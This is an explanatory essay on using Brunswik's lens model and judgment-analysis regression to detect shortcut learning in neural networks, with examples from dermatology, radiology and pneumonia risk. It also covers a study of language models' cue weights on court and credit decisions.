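# Judgment analysis as a test for shortcut learning in neural networks

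## Judging from imperfect cues: the lens model and the shortcut problem

Judgment analysis is a set of statistical methods for finding which pieces of information a person relies on when making a judgment. In a typical study, a doctor or a weather forecaster judges a few dozen cases, and researchers estimate from the answers how much each piece of information counted. The methods grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist in Vienna and later in Berkeley. Researchers who build neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, face a related problem called shortcut learning, in which a network gives right answers by relying on something that has little to do with the task.

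Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This puzzled the experimenters, because a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats turned out to be using only the smell of the paint, which differed between colours. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared.

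The story is second-hand, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a finding. It rests on a personal communication to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, though *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version in The Gradient by three of the same authors, places the experiment in an Oxford laboratory. In the story, the rats' scores were genuine, but the experimenters drew the wrong conclusion from them.

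### Brunswik's lens

Brunswik's lens model gives a vocabulary for describing that mistake. It starts from the fact that people mostly have to judge things they cannot observe directly. A forecaster cannot see tomorrow's temperature, but has today's temperature, today's rainfall and other readings, which are all imperfect guides to it. In the model's terms, tomorrow's temperature is the criterion and the readings are cues. The judge is whoever or whatever combines the cues into an answer, which here can include a rat or a neural network.

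The model's diagram has the criterion at a point on the left, the judge's answer at a point on the right, and a column of cues between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and come together again at the answer. Brunswik compared this shape to light spreading from a point, passing through a convex lens and meeting at a focus on the far side, in a 1943 passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reprints.

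The lines on the left of the diagram stand for validity, which is how strongly each cue is related to the criterion, whether or not anybody is paying attention to it. The lines on the right stand for utilization, or how strongly the judge's answers depend on each cue. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes the modern version, in which further lines connect the cues to one another, since cues usually overlap in what they indicate. A long arc also joins the criterion to the judge's answers, and it stands for achievement, the agreement between the answers and the truth.

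In the rats' maze, the criterion was the rewarded choice, and colour and smell were both valid cues to it. A rat with excellent colour vision and a rat with an excellent sense of smell would have earned the same score. Their diagrams would match on the left and along the arc, and differ only in the lines on the right, which the score does not measure.

Brunswik thought that organisms do well to learn several cues and let one stand in for another, because any single cue may fail. He would not have called the nose a defect. Whether using a cue is proper or counts as cheating depends on what somebody wanted the judge to be able to do, which the lens model itself does not specify.

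### Correlation and regression weights

Brunswik and his successors measured the strength of a line in the diagram by correlation, which is how closely two quantities rise and fall together over a set of cases. For example, to correlate morning cloud cover with afternoon rainfall over a hundred days, we first convert each measurement to standard units by subtracting that quantity's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread). We then multiply the two figures for each day and average the hundred products. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the days, plotted on a graph, fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one, and near 0 when a straight line would be little or no help in guessing rainfall from cloud cover. Yes-or-no properties can be correlated the same way, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

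Correlation alone can mislead about what a judge is using. Suppose a forecaster attends only to cloud, and suppose that cloud and humidity correlate at 0.7. If the forecasts follow cloud exactly, they will also correlate at 0.7 with humidity, which the forecaster never checked. Regression deals with this by taking the cues together. The analyst finds the equation

predicted forecast = b₀ + b₁ × cloud + b₂ × humidity

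whose predictions miss the actual forecasts by the smallest total of squared errors. The weight b₁ is the change in the prediction when cloud goes up by one unit and humidity stays where it is. For this forecaster, cloud gets all the weight and humidity gets zero. The trick depends on there being some mornings that are humid but clear, or dry but overcast. If the two cues never came apart, no arithmetic could separate them.

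An analyst can fit such an equation to either half of the lens. An equation that predicts the actual weather from the cues describes the environment, while one that predicts the forecaster's answers from the same cues describes the forecaster. Judgment analysts call fitting the second equation "capturing" the forecaster's policy.

### From perception to judgment analysis

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the lens to Fritz Heider, Brunswik's colleague in Vienna, who drew early versions in his notebooks but had little interest in experiments or measurement. Brunswik supplied both, and used the model mainly to study perception, such as how people judge the size or distance of an object from its image on the retina.

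His student Kenneth Hammond extended this work to expert judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the main study in Hammond's landmark 1955 paper. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. A regression equation using the four most valid Rorschach cues reached 0.479, so the typical clinician did about as well as a weighted sum of those four cues could.

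The results so far concern only accuracy. Hammond then fitted a separate equation to each clinician's estimates, which showed that the clinicians differed in how they used the cues. Some used cues with no validity, and others neglected valid ones. To check that the equations captured real patterns in the clinicians' judgments, Hammond built each one from 39 patients and used it to predict the clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, much higher than the correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the patients' IQs.

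The clinicians could not accurately report how much weight they gave each cue, which is one reason to infer the weights from their answers. In 1955, Hammond proposed treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". This was a provocative way to describe a psychologist at the time, but it applies fairly naturally to a neural network.

In a companion study, clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Nobody had an objective measure of the outcome, so Hammond could compare the clinicians only with each other. This one-sided kind of research became the most common, under the names "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis". In the 1960s, Hammond and others also worked out the two-sided version in a formula known as the lens model equation, which breaks achievement into parts. The two-sided version is better for studying shortcuts,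 because the right half of the lens can show that a judge uses a cue, but the left half is needed to show whether and when using it is a mistake.

Hammond later regretted relying so heavily on regression. The lens model does not require regression, and a judge whose answers fit a weighted sum may not be computing one. The same caution applies to a neural network, which can combine its inputs in ways far more complicated than a weighted sum.

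### How a network learns, and what a test score leaves out

The networks discussed here learn from labelled cases. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They collected 21,804 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign, and set aside a random fifth. They trained a standard image network on the rest. Such a network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and, through layers of arithmetic, computes a probability that the lesion is malignant. The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable numbers (also called weights, though they are not the regression weights above). After each batch of photographs, the training program compares the probabilities with the labels and adjusts these numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Nauta and colleagues started with a network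 already trained on other images, adjusted only its last layers, and went through the training photographs ten times.

This procedure pushes the network to agree with the labels using any property of the photographs that helps, whether or not that property has to do with the lesions.

Testing a network on the photographs set aside can reveal that it fits the training cases but gets new ones wrong. It doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a random split puts the same coincidences in both sets, and a rule that relies on them still works in the test. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All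 three rules score well on test pictures with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the data at hand but fails in the conditions the system was meant for. A high test score shows only that the rule works on the data at hand.

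The photographs that Nauta and colleagues used contained a shortcut of this sort. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones did. When they pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions, the share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The share also fell for a network retrained on images without patches, from 83.9% to 51.2%, so the oddity of the altered images may explain some of the drop, but the original network's drop was about twice as large.

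### The lesion and the ruler

Rulers are a more ordinary hazard than coloured patches, which are slightly artificial. Dermatologists often lay a small ruler beside a lesion to show its size, and as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, they measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the photograph is associated with malignancy. The doctor was presumably worried by how the lesion looked, so Attia and Mukherjee seem not quite right to add that the association has nothing to do with its appearance. The ruler reflects another judge's opinion of the lesion, which is part of why it is hard to separate from the lesion itself.

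Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, showed directly that rulers can sway a network in commercial use. They took images of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars of six designs. Without a scale bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as harmless. With four of the six designs, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network was calling every mole a melanoma. The experiment is strong evidence about the right half of the lens but much weaker evidence about the left half, because the network's training images are proprietary and outsiders cannot check how often rulers accompanied melanomas in them. To study the effect, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, had to create the bias themselves by taking public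 images, removing the benign lesions with rulers and duplicating the malignant ones.

In unmodified public datasets, the link between artefacts and malignancy may be weaker than these examples suggest. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled about 3,500 images by hand for seven artefacts, including rulers, hair and dark corners, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. Yet in earlier work they cite, networks trained on images with a black box covering the lesion and at least 70% of the picture still ranked a malignant case above a benign one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Something outside the lesion was informative, and Bissoto and colleagues suspect it may be too subtle for a person to spot.

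In a simplified version of the ruler case, a network estimates the probability that a skin lesion in a photograph is malignant. The criterion is whether the lesion is malignant. The cues include features of the lesion, such as an irregular border or uneven colour, and the presence of a ruler. In the training environment, the hospital archive the network learned from, a ruler often lies beside malignant lesions and seldom beside others. In the target environment, say a clinic where a nurse puts a ruler in every photograph, the ruler carries no information. A network that relies on the ruler would pass a test on the archive but flag many benign moles at the clinic as malignant.

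Unlike Hammond's clinicians, the network can grade ten thousand photographs without fatigue. Researchers can also examine its internal workings, using attribution methods that divide an answer among the parts of the image or probes that read its internal activations. But they start with photographs and answers, as Hammond did. Can they use methods built for human judges to tell from these alone whether the network relies on the lesion or the ruler?

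## What it means for a cue to be valid

In the hospital archive, a ruler and an irregular border both help to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The ruler is therefore informative there, even if we call it a shortcut. It helps to define what makes a cue valid, and in which settings, before asking which of the two a network relies on.

Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the criterion across the cases in a stated environment. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, calculated it by correlating one feature of the environment with another, without using the judge's responses.

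In one of Brunswik's studies, 25 students rated the intelligence of 46 soldiers they had never met from photographs. Brunswik also compared the soldiers' external features, such as height, with their actual intelligence. Even the most promising features correlated with it at no more than about 0.25, below the 0.3 or so needed to distinguish a correlation from chance in so small a sample. The students' ratings had practically no correlation with the soldiers' intelligence, which is unsurprising if the photographs contained so little information about it. Brunswik's measures of intelligence, two tests and the soldiers' ratings of one another, also agreed poorly. A cue will rarely correlate well with a badly measured criterion, or with inaccurate labels in a network's training data.

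### When correlation and weight disagree

A cue also has a weight in any regression that predicts the criterion from several cues. Some accounts call this weight the cue's validity, which can cause confusion because the weight and the cue's correlation with the criterion can have opposite signs.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying was lower than the general population's.

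Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without it fared as follows:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 15 of 100 died (15%) | 60 of 1,000 died (6%) |
| No asthma | 2 of 100 died (2%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 110 of 1,000 died (11%) |

Over all 2,000 patients, asthma goes with a lower risk of death, and the correlation is −0.09. But within each kind of care, the asthmatic patients died more often, by three percentage points. A regression on both cues gives

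predicted risk = 12% + 3% × asthma − 10% × intensive care

where each cue is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight on asthma is now positive. With two cues in standard units, the general formula for the weight on cue 1 is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two cues with the criterion and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The subtraction removes what cue 1 owes to the company it keeps. Here r₁ is −0.090, r₂ is −0.136 and r₁₂ is 0.8, so β₁ comes out at about +0.05.

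Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. We can use the correlation to adjust our estimate if asthma is all we know about a patient. The weight describes how risk differs between patients with and without asthma who had the same care, and it depends on which other cues are in the equation. The real dataset that Caruana and colleagues used had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, and none recorded how aggressively the hospital treated the pneumonia. In a regression on those features, asthma still appeared to lower the risk. Adding the missing cue would not have made the model usable for deciding whom to admit, because that decision comes before anyone has chosen the treatment.

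It is clearer to keep the word "validity" for the correlation and to call the other number a weight.

### The other "ecological validity"

Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity", a phrase most psychologists now use for how closely a study resembles everyday life. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) follow Hammond in tracing the change to confusion with representative design, another of Brunswik's ideas. Representative design means sampling a study's cases from the environment one wants to draw conclusions about, so that the cues keep their natural correlations. They complain that researchers use the newer sense, without defining it, to dismiss each other's experiments.

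Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both senses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. That connection seems right, but it makes realism a poor guide to whether a test is valid. Every photograph in the dermatology archive shows a real patient, so a test on the archive is realistic. It is still a bad test for the clinic where every picture has a ruler, because the ruler has no validity there.

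### Four properties of a cue

Definitions of a shortcut often combine several ideas. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, describes shortcuts as "non-causal, task-irrelevant signals" that are predictive in the training data but unstable elsewhere. This definition involves four separate questions: whether a cue predicts the criterion in the training data, whether it does so in other data, whether a causal path connects the cue and the criterion, and whether the designer meant the network to use the cue.

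These properties do not always occur together, even in that paper's example of a network that uses chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to let out the air trapped around the lung, so the collapse leads to the drain, and the association should hold in any hospital that treats the condition this way. The cue is causally related to the condition and not especially unstable. But a network that relies on drains will identify the patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and miss the ones who still need a diagnosis.

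A hospital's mark on an X-ray is a more familiar kind of shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess. The token predicts pneumonia in the pooled data, but it doesn't cause the disease, and nobody intended the network to use it. It also has no validity within a single hospital if every scan there carries the same token, because it can't separate the sick patients from the healthy ones.

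The asthma case is harder. The cue predicts survival, and it would probably do so at any hospital that sends asthmatic patients to intensive care. The link is even causal, since asthma leads to treatment that prevents deaths, so removing shortcuts by keeping only causal cues would have left this one in. The danger is that the hospital might act on the prediction by sending asthmatic patients home, where they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

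Whether the cue is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that a model with the asthma pattern was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know how patients will fare under the care that hospitals already give. An expert can easily repair a readable model by setting the weight on asthma to zero or making it positive. The 1990s team could have corrected its neural networks for asthma too. It rejected them, even though they were the most accurate models, because nobody could tell what other such patterns they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home.

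Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether a person avoided beer or refried beans, and published the results in Scientific Reports. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* gives the number of X-rays as more than 25,000. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks had an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. This means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the beer network ranks the two correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

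A score of 0.73 on so many images needs some source of information, and the researchers themselves ruled out "mere chance", so Health Imaging can't be quite right that nothing in the images could reliably have guided the networks. More likely, the images carried traces of where and how they were taken. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a related study from the same group, reports that a network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had produced a knee X-ray. Patients differed between centres, so their drinking may well have differed too. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, a statement from the researchers' institution, says that attempts to remove such clues were only marginally successful because the networks would pick up others instead. This doesn't prove that the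 beer network used the centre, since the researchers warn that a network's ability to learn a variable does not show that it uses that variable in another task.

Some of the signal might also work at other clinics, since men there would also tend to have larger knees and drink more beer. In any case, the network had no proper cue to use instead, because nobody knows of one in the knee that shows whether someone drinks beer. The researchers chose the task because it was absurd.

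### Geirhos and colleagues' definition

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules rather than cues. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer, and they arrange the rules in nested sets:

all rules ⊃ rules that fit the training cases ⊃ rules that also pass a test on new cases from the same source ⊃ rules that also pass tests on systematically different cases

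In the example of stars and moons, answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is useless because every picture contains one, so this rule belongs only to the outermost set. A rule overfits if it fits the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source, which an ordinary test will catch. A shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails when the cases change, while the intended rule still works on the changed cases.

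Classifying rules has an advantage over classifying cues, because a cue is only a property of a photograph. A network might give a ruler so little weight that its answers rarely depend on it. The problem is a rule that works only when the ruler is informative.

The innermost set is less definite than it looks in the diagram, because it depends on how the experimenter chooses to change the cases. If the experimenter varies the size of the shapes, a rule that counts white pixels fails and a rule based on position still works. If the shapes are moved instead, the position rule fails and the pixel-counting rule still works. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. What a network learns also depends on how it is built. The network that learned position was fully connected, so every pixel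 had its own adjustable numbers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned that shortcut.

A cue's validity depends on the environment, so a shortcut can rely on a valid cue. Usually the cue has high validity in the training environment, which is why training rewards the network for using it, but little validity, or validity of the opposite sign, in the target environment. Brunswik's lens then needs two left halves, one for the archive (the training environment) and one for the clinic (the target environment), and we compare both with the network's single right half. The asthma case doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because the target environment changes once the hospital starts to act on the model's answers.

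### Who chooses the target environment

A seemingly harmless choice of cases can greatly change a cue's validity. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig examined cues for guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants, measuring validity as the percentage of correct guesses among pairs where only one city has the feature. Having an intercity railway station was 77% valid among the 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but 0% valid among the 16 with more than 300,000. Presumably nearly all of those 16 had such a station, which left few pairs to compare, and in each of those pairs the city without a station was larger. Hoffrage had taken part in earlier research that set the threshold at 100,000, and admits to not having known at the time how much depended on it.

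They don't think there is a single right set of cases. A fair sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 10 largest or the 500 largest. Describing cases as "real-world" doesn't settle which set to use either. Holleman and colleagues quote Hammond's remark that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'", by which he meant that the phrase specifies no conditions. Researchers have to say which situations they want their results to apply to.

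For a neural network, whoever assembles the test cases makes this choice, often without saying so. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests with a clear change from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. A difficult test makes sense for researchers deciding where to direct their efforts, but a clinic thinking of buying the network doesn't need one and would be happy if every model on offer passed. The clinic could test the network on every lesion it photographed in the past year, which is close to Hoffrage and Hertwig's advice to use a small and complete set where one exists.

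### Shortcuts that may be good evidence

Even after the environment is named, one can still argue that a supposed shortcut is legitimate evidence. A second doctor would be foolish to ignore the suspicion that made a colleague reach for the ruler. A patient at a hospital where pneumonia is common is more likely to have it. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, warns that networks can estimate a patient's age from the image, which can bias their predictions of an enlarged heart, a condition more common in older people. But age is a valid cue to an enlarged heart in most places, and doctors routinely take it into account.

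Validity alone doesn't determine whether a network should use a cue. Sometimes an outside rule decides, as when a law forbids lenders to use an attribute that predicts default. More often, it depends on what the user already knows. A radiologist who wants to know whether the heart in an image is enlarged usually has the patient's age on file. If the network has based its answer on age without the radiologist knowing, and the radiologist then adjusts for age, the same evidence counts twice. This is most likely to harm young patients whose hearts are enlarged.

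## How judgment analysis infers what a judge relies on

Anyone with the photographs and the diagnoses can calculate how valid a ruler is as a cue without running the network. Utilization is harder to estimate because it has to be inferred from the network's answers. Judgment analysts estimate it in six steps. They choose the cues, sample the cases, code each cue in each case, collect the judge's answers, fit a regression that predicts those answers from the cues, and compare the regression's weights with another set of weights.

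### From photographs to weights

For the network that grades skin lesions, the list of cues might be an irregular border, uneven colour, width, visible hair and a ruler. The list needs to include both the properties doctors want the network to use and those the analyst suspects it uses, because a regression can only give weight to cues on the list.

Following Brunswik's representative design, the analyst then draws photographs at random from the archive or the clinic, so that the cues occur together as often as they do in practice. Someone follows written instructions to record the value of every cue in each photograph. The network receives only the photographs, and the analyst records the probability of malignancy it gives for each one. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because it distinguishes a borderline mole from an obvious one.

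Judgment analysis fits a separate regression to each judge. If half of a group of doctors looked only at the border and the other half only at the colour, an equation fitted to their average answers would give the two cues equal weight and describe none of the doctors. Copies of a network trained from different random starting points could differ in the same way.

Many judges give only yes-or-no answers. A plain weighted sum can come out below 0 or above 1, which makes no sense as a probability, so analysts use logistic regression instead:

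log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × border + b₂ × colour + b₃ × ruler

Here p is the probability that the judge answers "malignant", and p / (1 − p) is the odds. If b₃ is 2, a ruler multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Adding a ruler to a photograph that the judge has a 50% chance of calling "malignant" would raise that chance to 88%.

Oddly, this method breaks down when a cue works too well. The commercial network that Winkler and colleagues tested called every mole a melanoma when the image had one particular scale bar. For a judge like that, b₃ has no best value, because raising it always improves the fit a little more. Ridge regression solves the problem by charging for large weights. The computer minimizes

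misfit + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

where the analyst sets λ, the price. The weights then stay finite, but they all come out too small, and cues that usually occur together tend to share the weight between them. It is safer to compare the pattern of weights between two judges than their absolute sizes.

Comparing weights within one judge requires putting the cues on a common scale, since a weight per millimetre of width and a weight per ruler are in different units. Analysts usually standardize the cues first, measuring each in standard deviations. The standardized weight then depends partly on how much the cue varies across cases. Suppose a ruler adds 3 to the log-odds. If half the photographs contain a ruler, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the standardized weight is 1.5. If only 2% do, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the weight drops to 0.42, although the network is the same. A rare shortcut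 can look minor in a table of standardized weights and still decide the answer whenever it appears. Relative weights, which express each cue's standardized weight as a share of the total, have the same problem.

The number of cases needed depends on how precisely the analyst wants to know the weights. In an ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated, standardized cues, the standard error of a standardized weight is roughly

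√((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1))

where n is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and R² is the share of the variation in the judge's answers that the cues account for. With 10 cues, 50 cases and an R² of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11, so a weight of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 cases it is 0.02. A common rule of thumb is five to ten cases per cue, which is about what a human judge will put up with. Overlapping cues need more. For yes-or-no answers, the number that counts is closer to the number of cases with the rarer answer, because a thousand photographs are little help if the network called only twenty of them malignant. A network will happily supply more answers, so the limit is usually the labour of coding the cues.

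For the last step, many analysts now use the cosine between two lists of weights. They multiply the lists cue by cue, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose dermatologists' weights on border, colour and ruler are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and a network's are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The cosine is 0.89, even though the network relies on the ruler almost as much as on colour. A high cosine therefore does not rule out a shortcut, and the individual weights are worth checking too. The cosine also does not account for how the cues overlap, unlike matching, the lens model's own measure of agreement.

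Some studies follow only part of the procedure. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* measures utilization by plain correlations between the average judgment of a trait and the average rating of each cue. This is simpler, but it can suggest that judges relied on cues they never used, as with the forecaster whose forecasts correlated with humidity only because humidity went with cloud. *Visual cues that predict intuitive risk perception in the case of HIV* leaves out the criterion, people's actual HIV status, and studies only the impression of risk. The researchers first checked that their raters agreed, then tested whether a model built from several cues could predict impressions in new data. They also tested whether a model trained on one kind of impression, such as trustworthiness, could predict another, such as risk, which is a good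 way to find out whether two apparently different judgments are really the same.

### Hoffman's point

A regression can predict a judge's answers well even if the judge reaches them in a quite different way. The psychologist Paul Hoffman warned about this in 1960, calling such models "paramorphic". The word comes from mineralogy, where a paramorph has the same chemical composition as another mineral but a different crystal structure.

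It is easy to construct an example. Suppose a doctor has to choose which of two moles to remove. The doctor picks the one with an irregular border. If both or neither have one, the doctor picks the one with uneven colour, and only if that also fails to separate them does size come into it. Now give each mole a score:

score = 4 × irregular border + 2 × uneven colour + 1 × large size

The mole with the higher score is always the one the doctor picks, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. But the doctor never added anything up, and often didn't look at the colour at all.

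The doctor's rule is a version of "take-the-best", one of the reasoning shortcuts that psychologists call heuristics. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared rules of this kind with weighted sums. They say only that a judge acts "as if" using a weighted sum, because the outcomes of such a sum are consistent with many different processes. The sensible rules they compared agreed more often than one might expect. The rules disagreed in 8–30% of the cases examined, and an analyst needs those cases to tell them apart.

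People find it hard to compute weighted sums of more than about three cues, which is one reason to doubt that they really judge this way. This doubt doesn't apply to a neural network, which computes mostly weighted sums. But the network sums pixels and internal quantities, not necessarily the five cues on the analyst's list.

Judgment analysis can miss a shortcut when a cue's effect depends on other cues. For example, a ruler in the photograph might raise a network's estimate of malignancy when the lesion is large and lower it when the lesion is small. These effects could nearly cancel across the archive, leaving the ruler with a weight close to zero. An analyst who looked only at the weights would then conclude that the network didn't rely on the ruler, even though it used the ruler in every photograph that had one. Adding a term for ruler × size would reveal the pattern, but only if the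 analyst thought to include it.

### Ten language models and a court

Most judgment analysis has studied human judges. Weller and Barkett (2026) applied it to large language models in *Whose Alignment?*. They wanted to know whether a model that makes decisions for an organisation weighs the evidence as the organisation does, or reaches the same decisions by weighing it differently.

The first organisation Weller and Barkett studied was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of its decisions under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. The cues were 45 yes-or-no features in nine families, covering matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models decided each case from a structured profile. Weller and Barkett then fitted one ridge logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's decisions,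 using the same standardized cues, and compared the weights by cosine similarity.

The models varied widely in how closely their weights matched the court's. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, at 0.844, followed closely by Grok 4.1 Fast (0.842) and GPT-5.4 (0.824). Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 were between 0.59 and 0.75. Mistral Large (0.083), DeepSeek-v3.2 (0.062) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.057) had weights almost unrelated to the court's, and GPT-5.4-nano's leaned slightly in the opposite direction (−0.211). Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how close it came.

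GPT-5.4-mini, the model with the highest cosine, also coded the 45 cues. A judge may well have an advantage if it also wrote the description of the evidence. The advantage can't have been large, since two other models did almost as well, but using a different coder would have removed this doubt about the result.

The court's own weights are also fairly rough, since the regression on its decisions had an AUC of only 0.714, where guessing would score 0.5. Much of what influenced the Strasbourg judges either was missing from the 45 features or depended on them in ways a weighted sum can't capture.

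Weller and Barkett also tried to change the models' weights. In one condition, they told each model which cues were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. The cosine rose for eight of the ten models, but the rise was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4-nano (up 0.906), Claude Haiku 4.5 (up 0.682) and Minimax M2.7 (up 0.176). In another condition, they showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. This raised the cosine about as much for Claude Haiku but lowered it by 0.346 for Grok, whose weights had started close to the court's.

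The instructions also let us check the method. If we tell a judge to rely on certain cues and the captured weights shift towards those cues, the weights are probably measuring something real about the judge's answers.

Across all ten models and three conditions, the cosine correlated at 0.85 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the court's decisions. This figure calls for caution because the thirty points come from only ten models, and some correlation is guaranteed, since a judge with the court's weights will tend to reach the court's decisions. The correlation also means that accuracy was a reasonably good guide to the weights here. The study shows that models can rely on different evidence from the court, but the models that did so also got most of the answers wrong, whereas a model using a shortcut would get most answers right on familiar data.

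### A bank's old loans

The second study used the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 cues each and a label of good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett gave all the cases to five of the models and analysed 600 of them, half good and half bad. A regression on the bank's labels classified 71.5% of these correctly. The models did much worse:

| Model | Cosine with the bank's weights | Accuracy | Applicants rated good risks | AUC for predicting the model's answers from the cues |
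|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.907 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% | 0.930 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 0.944 |

Each model applied a fairly stable policy that had almost nothing to do with the bank's. The models' accuracy was about what random guessing would produce, but the high AUCs in the last column rule that out, because no set of cues can predict random guesses. Weller and Barkett estimated these AUCs by cross-validation, fitting the equation on four-fifths of the cases and testing it on the remaining fifth, so they aren't high because of overfitting.

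The fit is probably better than it would be for a network that grades photographs. The models saw only the 20 cues that describe each loan applicant in this dataset, whereas a photograph contains a lot that nobody has coded. Some of the individual weights may still be unreliable, because DeepSeek rated only 33 applicants (5.5%) good risks, a small number for estimating the weights of 20 cues.

Accuracy and cosine again correlated, at 0.77, but the correlation fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Every model improved when told the bank's weights, by between 0.01 and 0.24, but none scored above 0.21. Grok overreacted to the other kind of feedback. When told that it approved fewer applicants than the historical 70%, it rated 99.5% of applicants good risks, which left too little variation to analyse.

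Copying the bank's weights might also be illegal, because three of the cues are protected attributes under modern anti-discrimination law: age, foreign-worker status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Weller and Barkett scaled each list of weights to a length of 1 and measured how much of it fell on each of the last two. The bank scored 0.16 on sex and marital status and 0.13 on foreign-worker status, about the same as on housing (0.16) or length of employment (0.17). The models averaged 0.08 on sex and marital status and 0.11 on foreign-worker status.

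These figures can't be percentages of a whole, because the bank's five published figures (the fifth is property, at 0.16) already add up to 0.78 without the applicant's checking account, which is a bigger factor. Presumably the squares of all the figures add up to 1. If so, sex and marital status account for under 3% of the bank's total.

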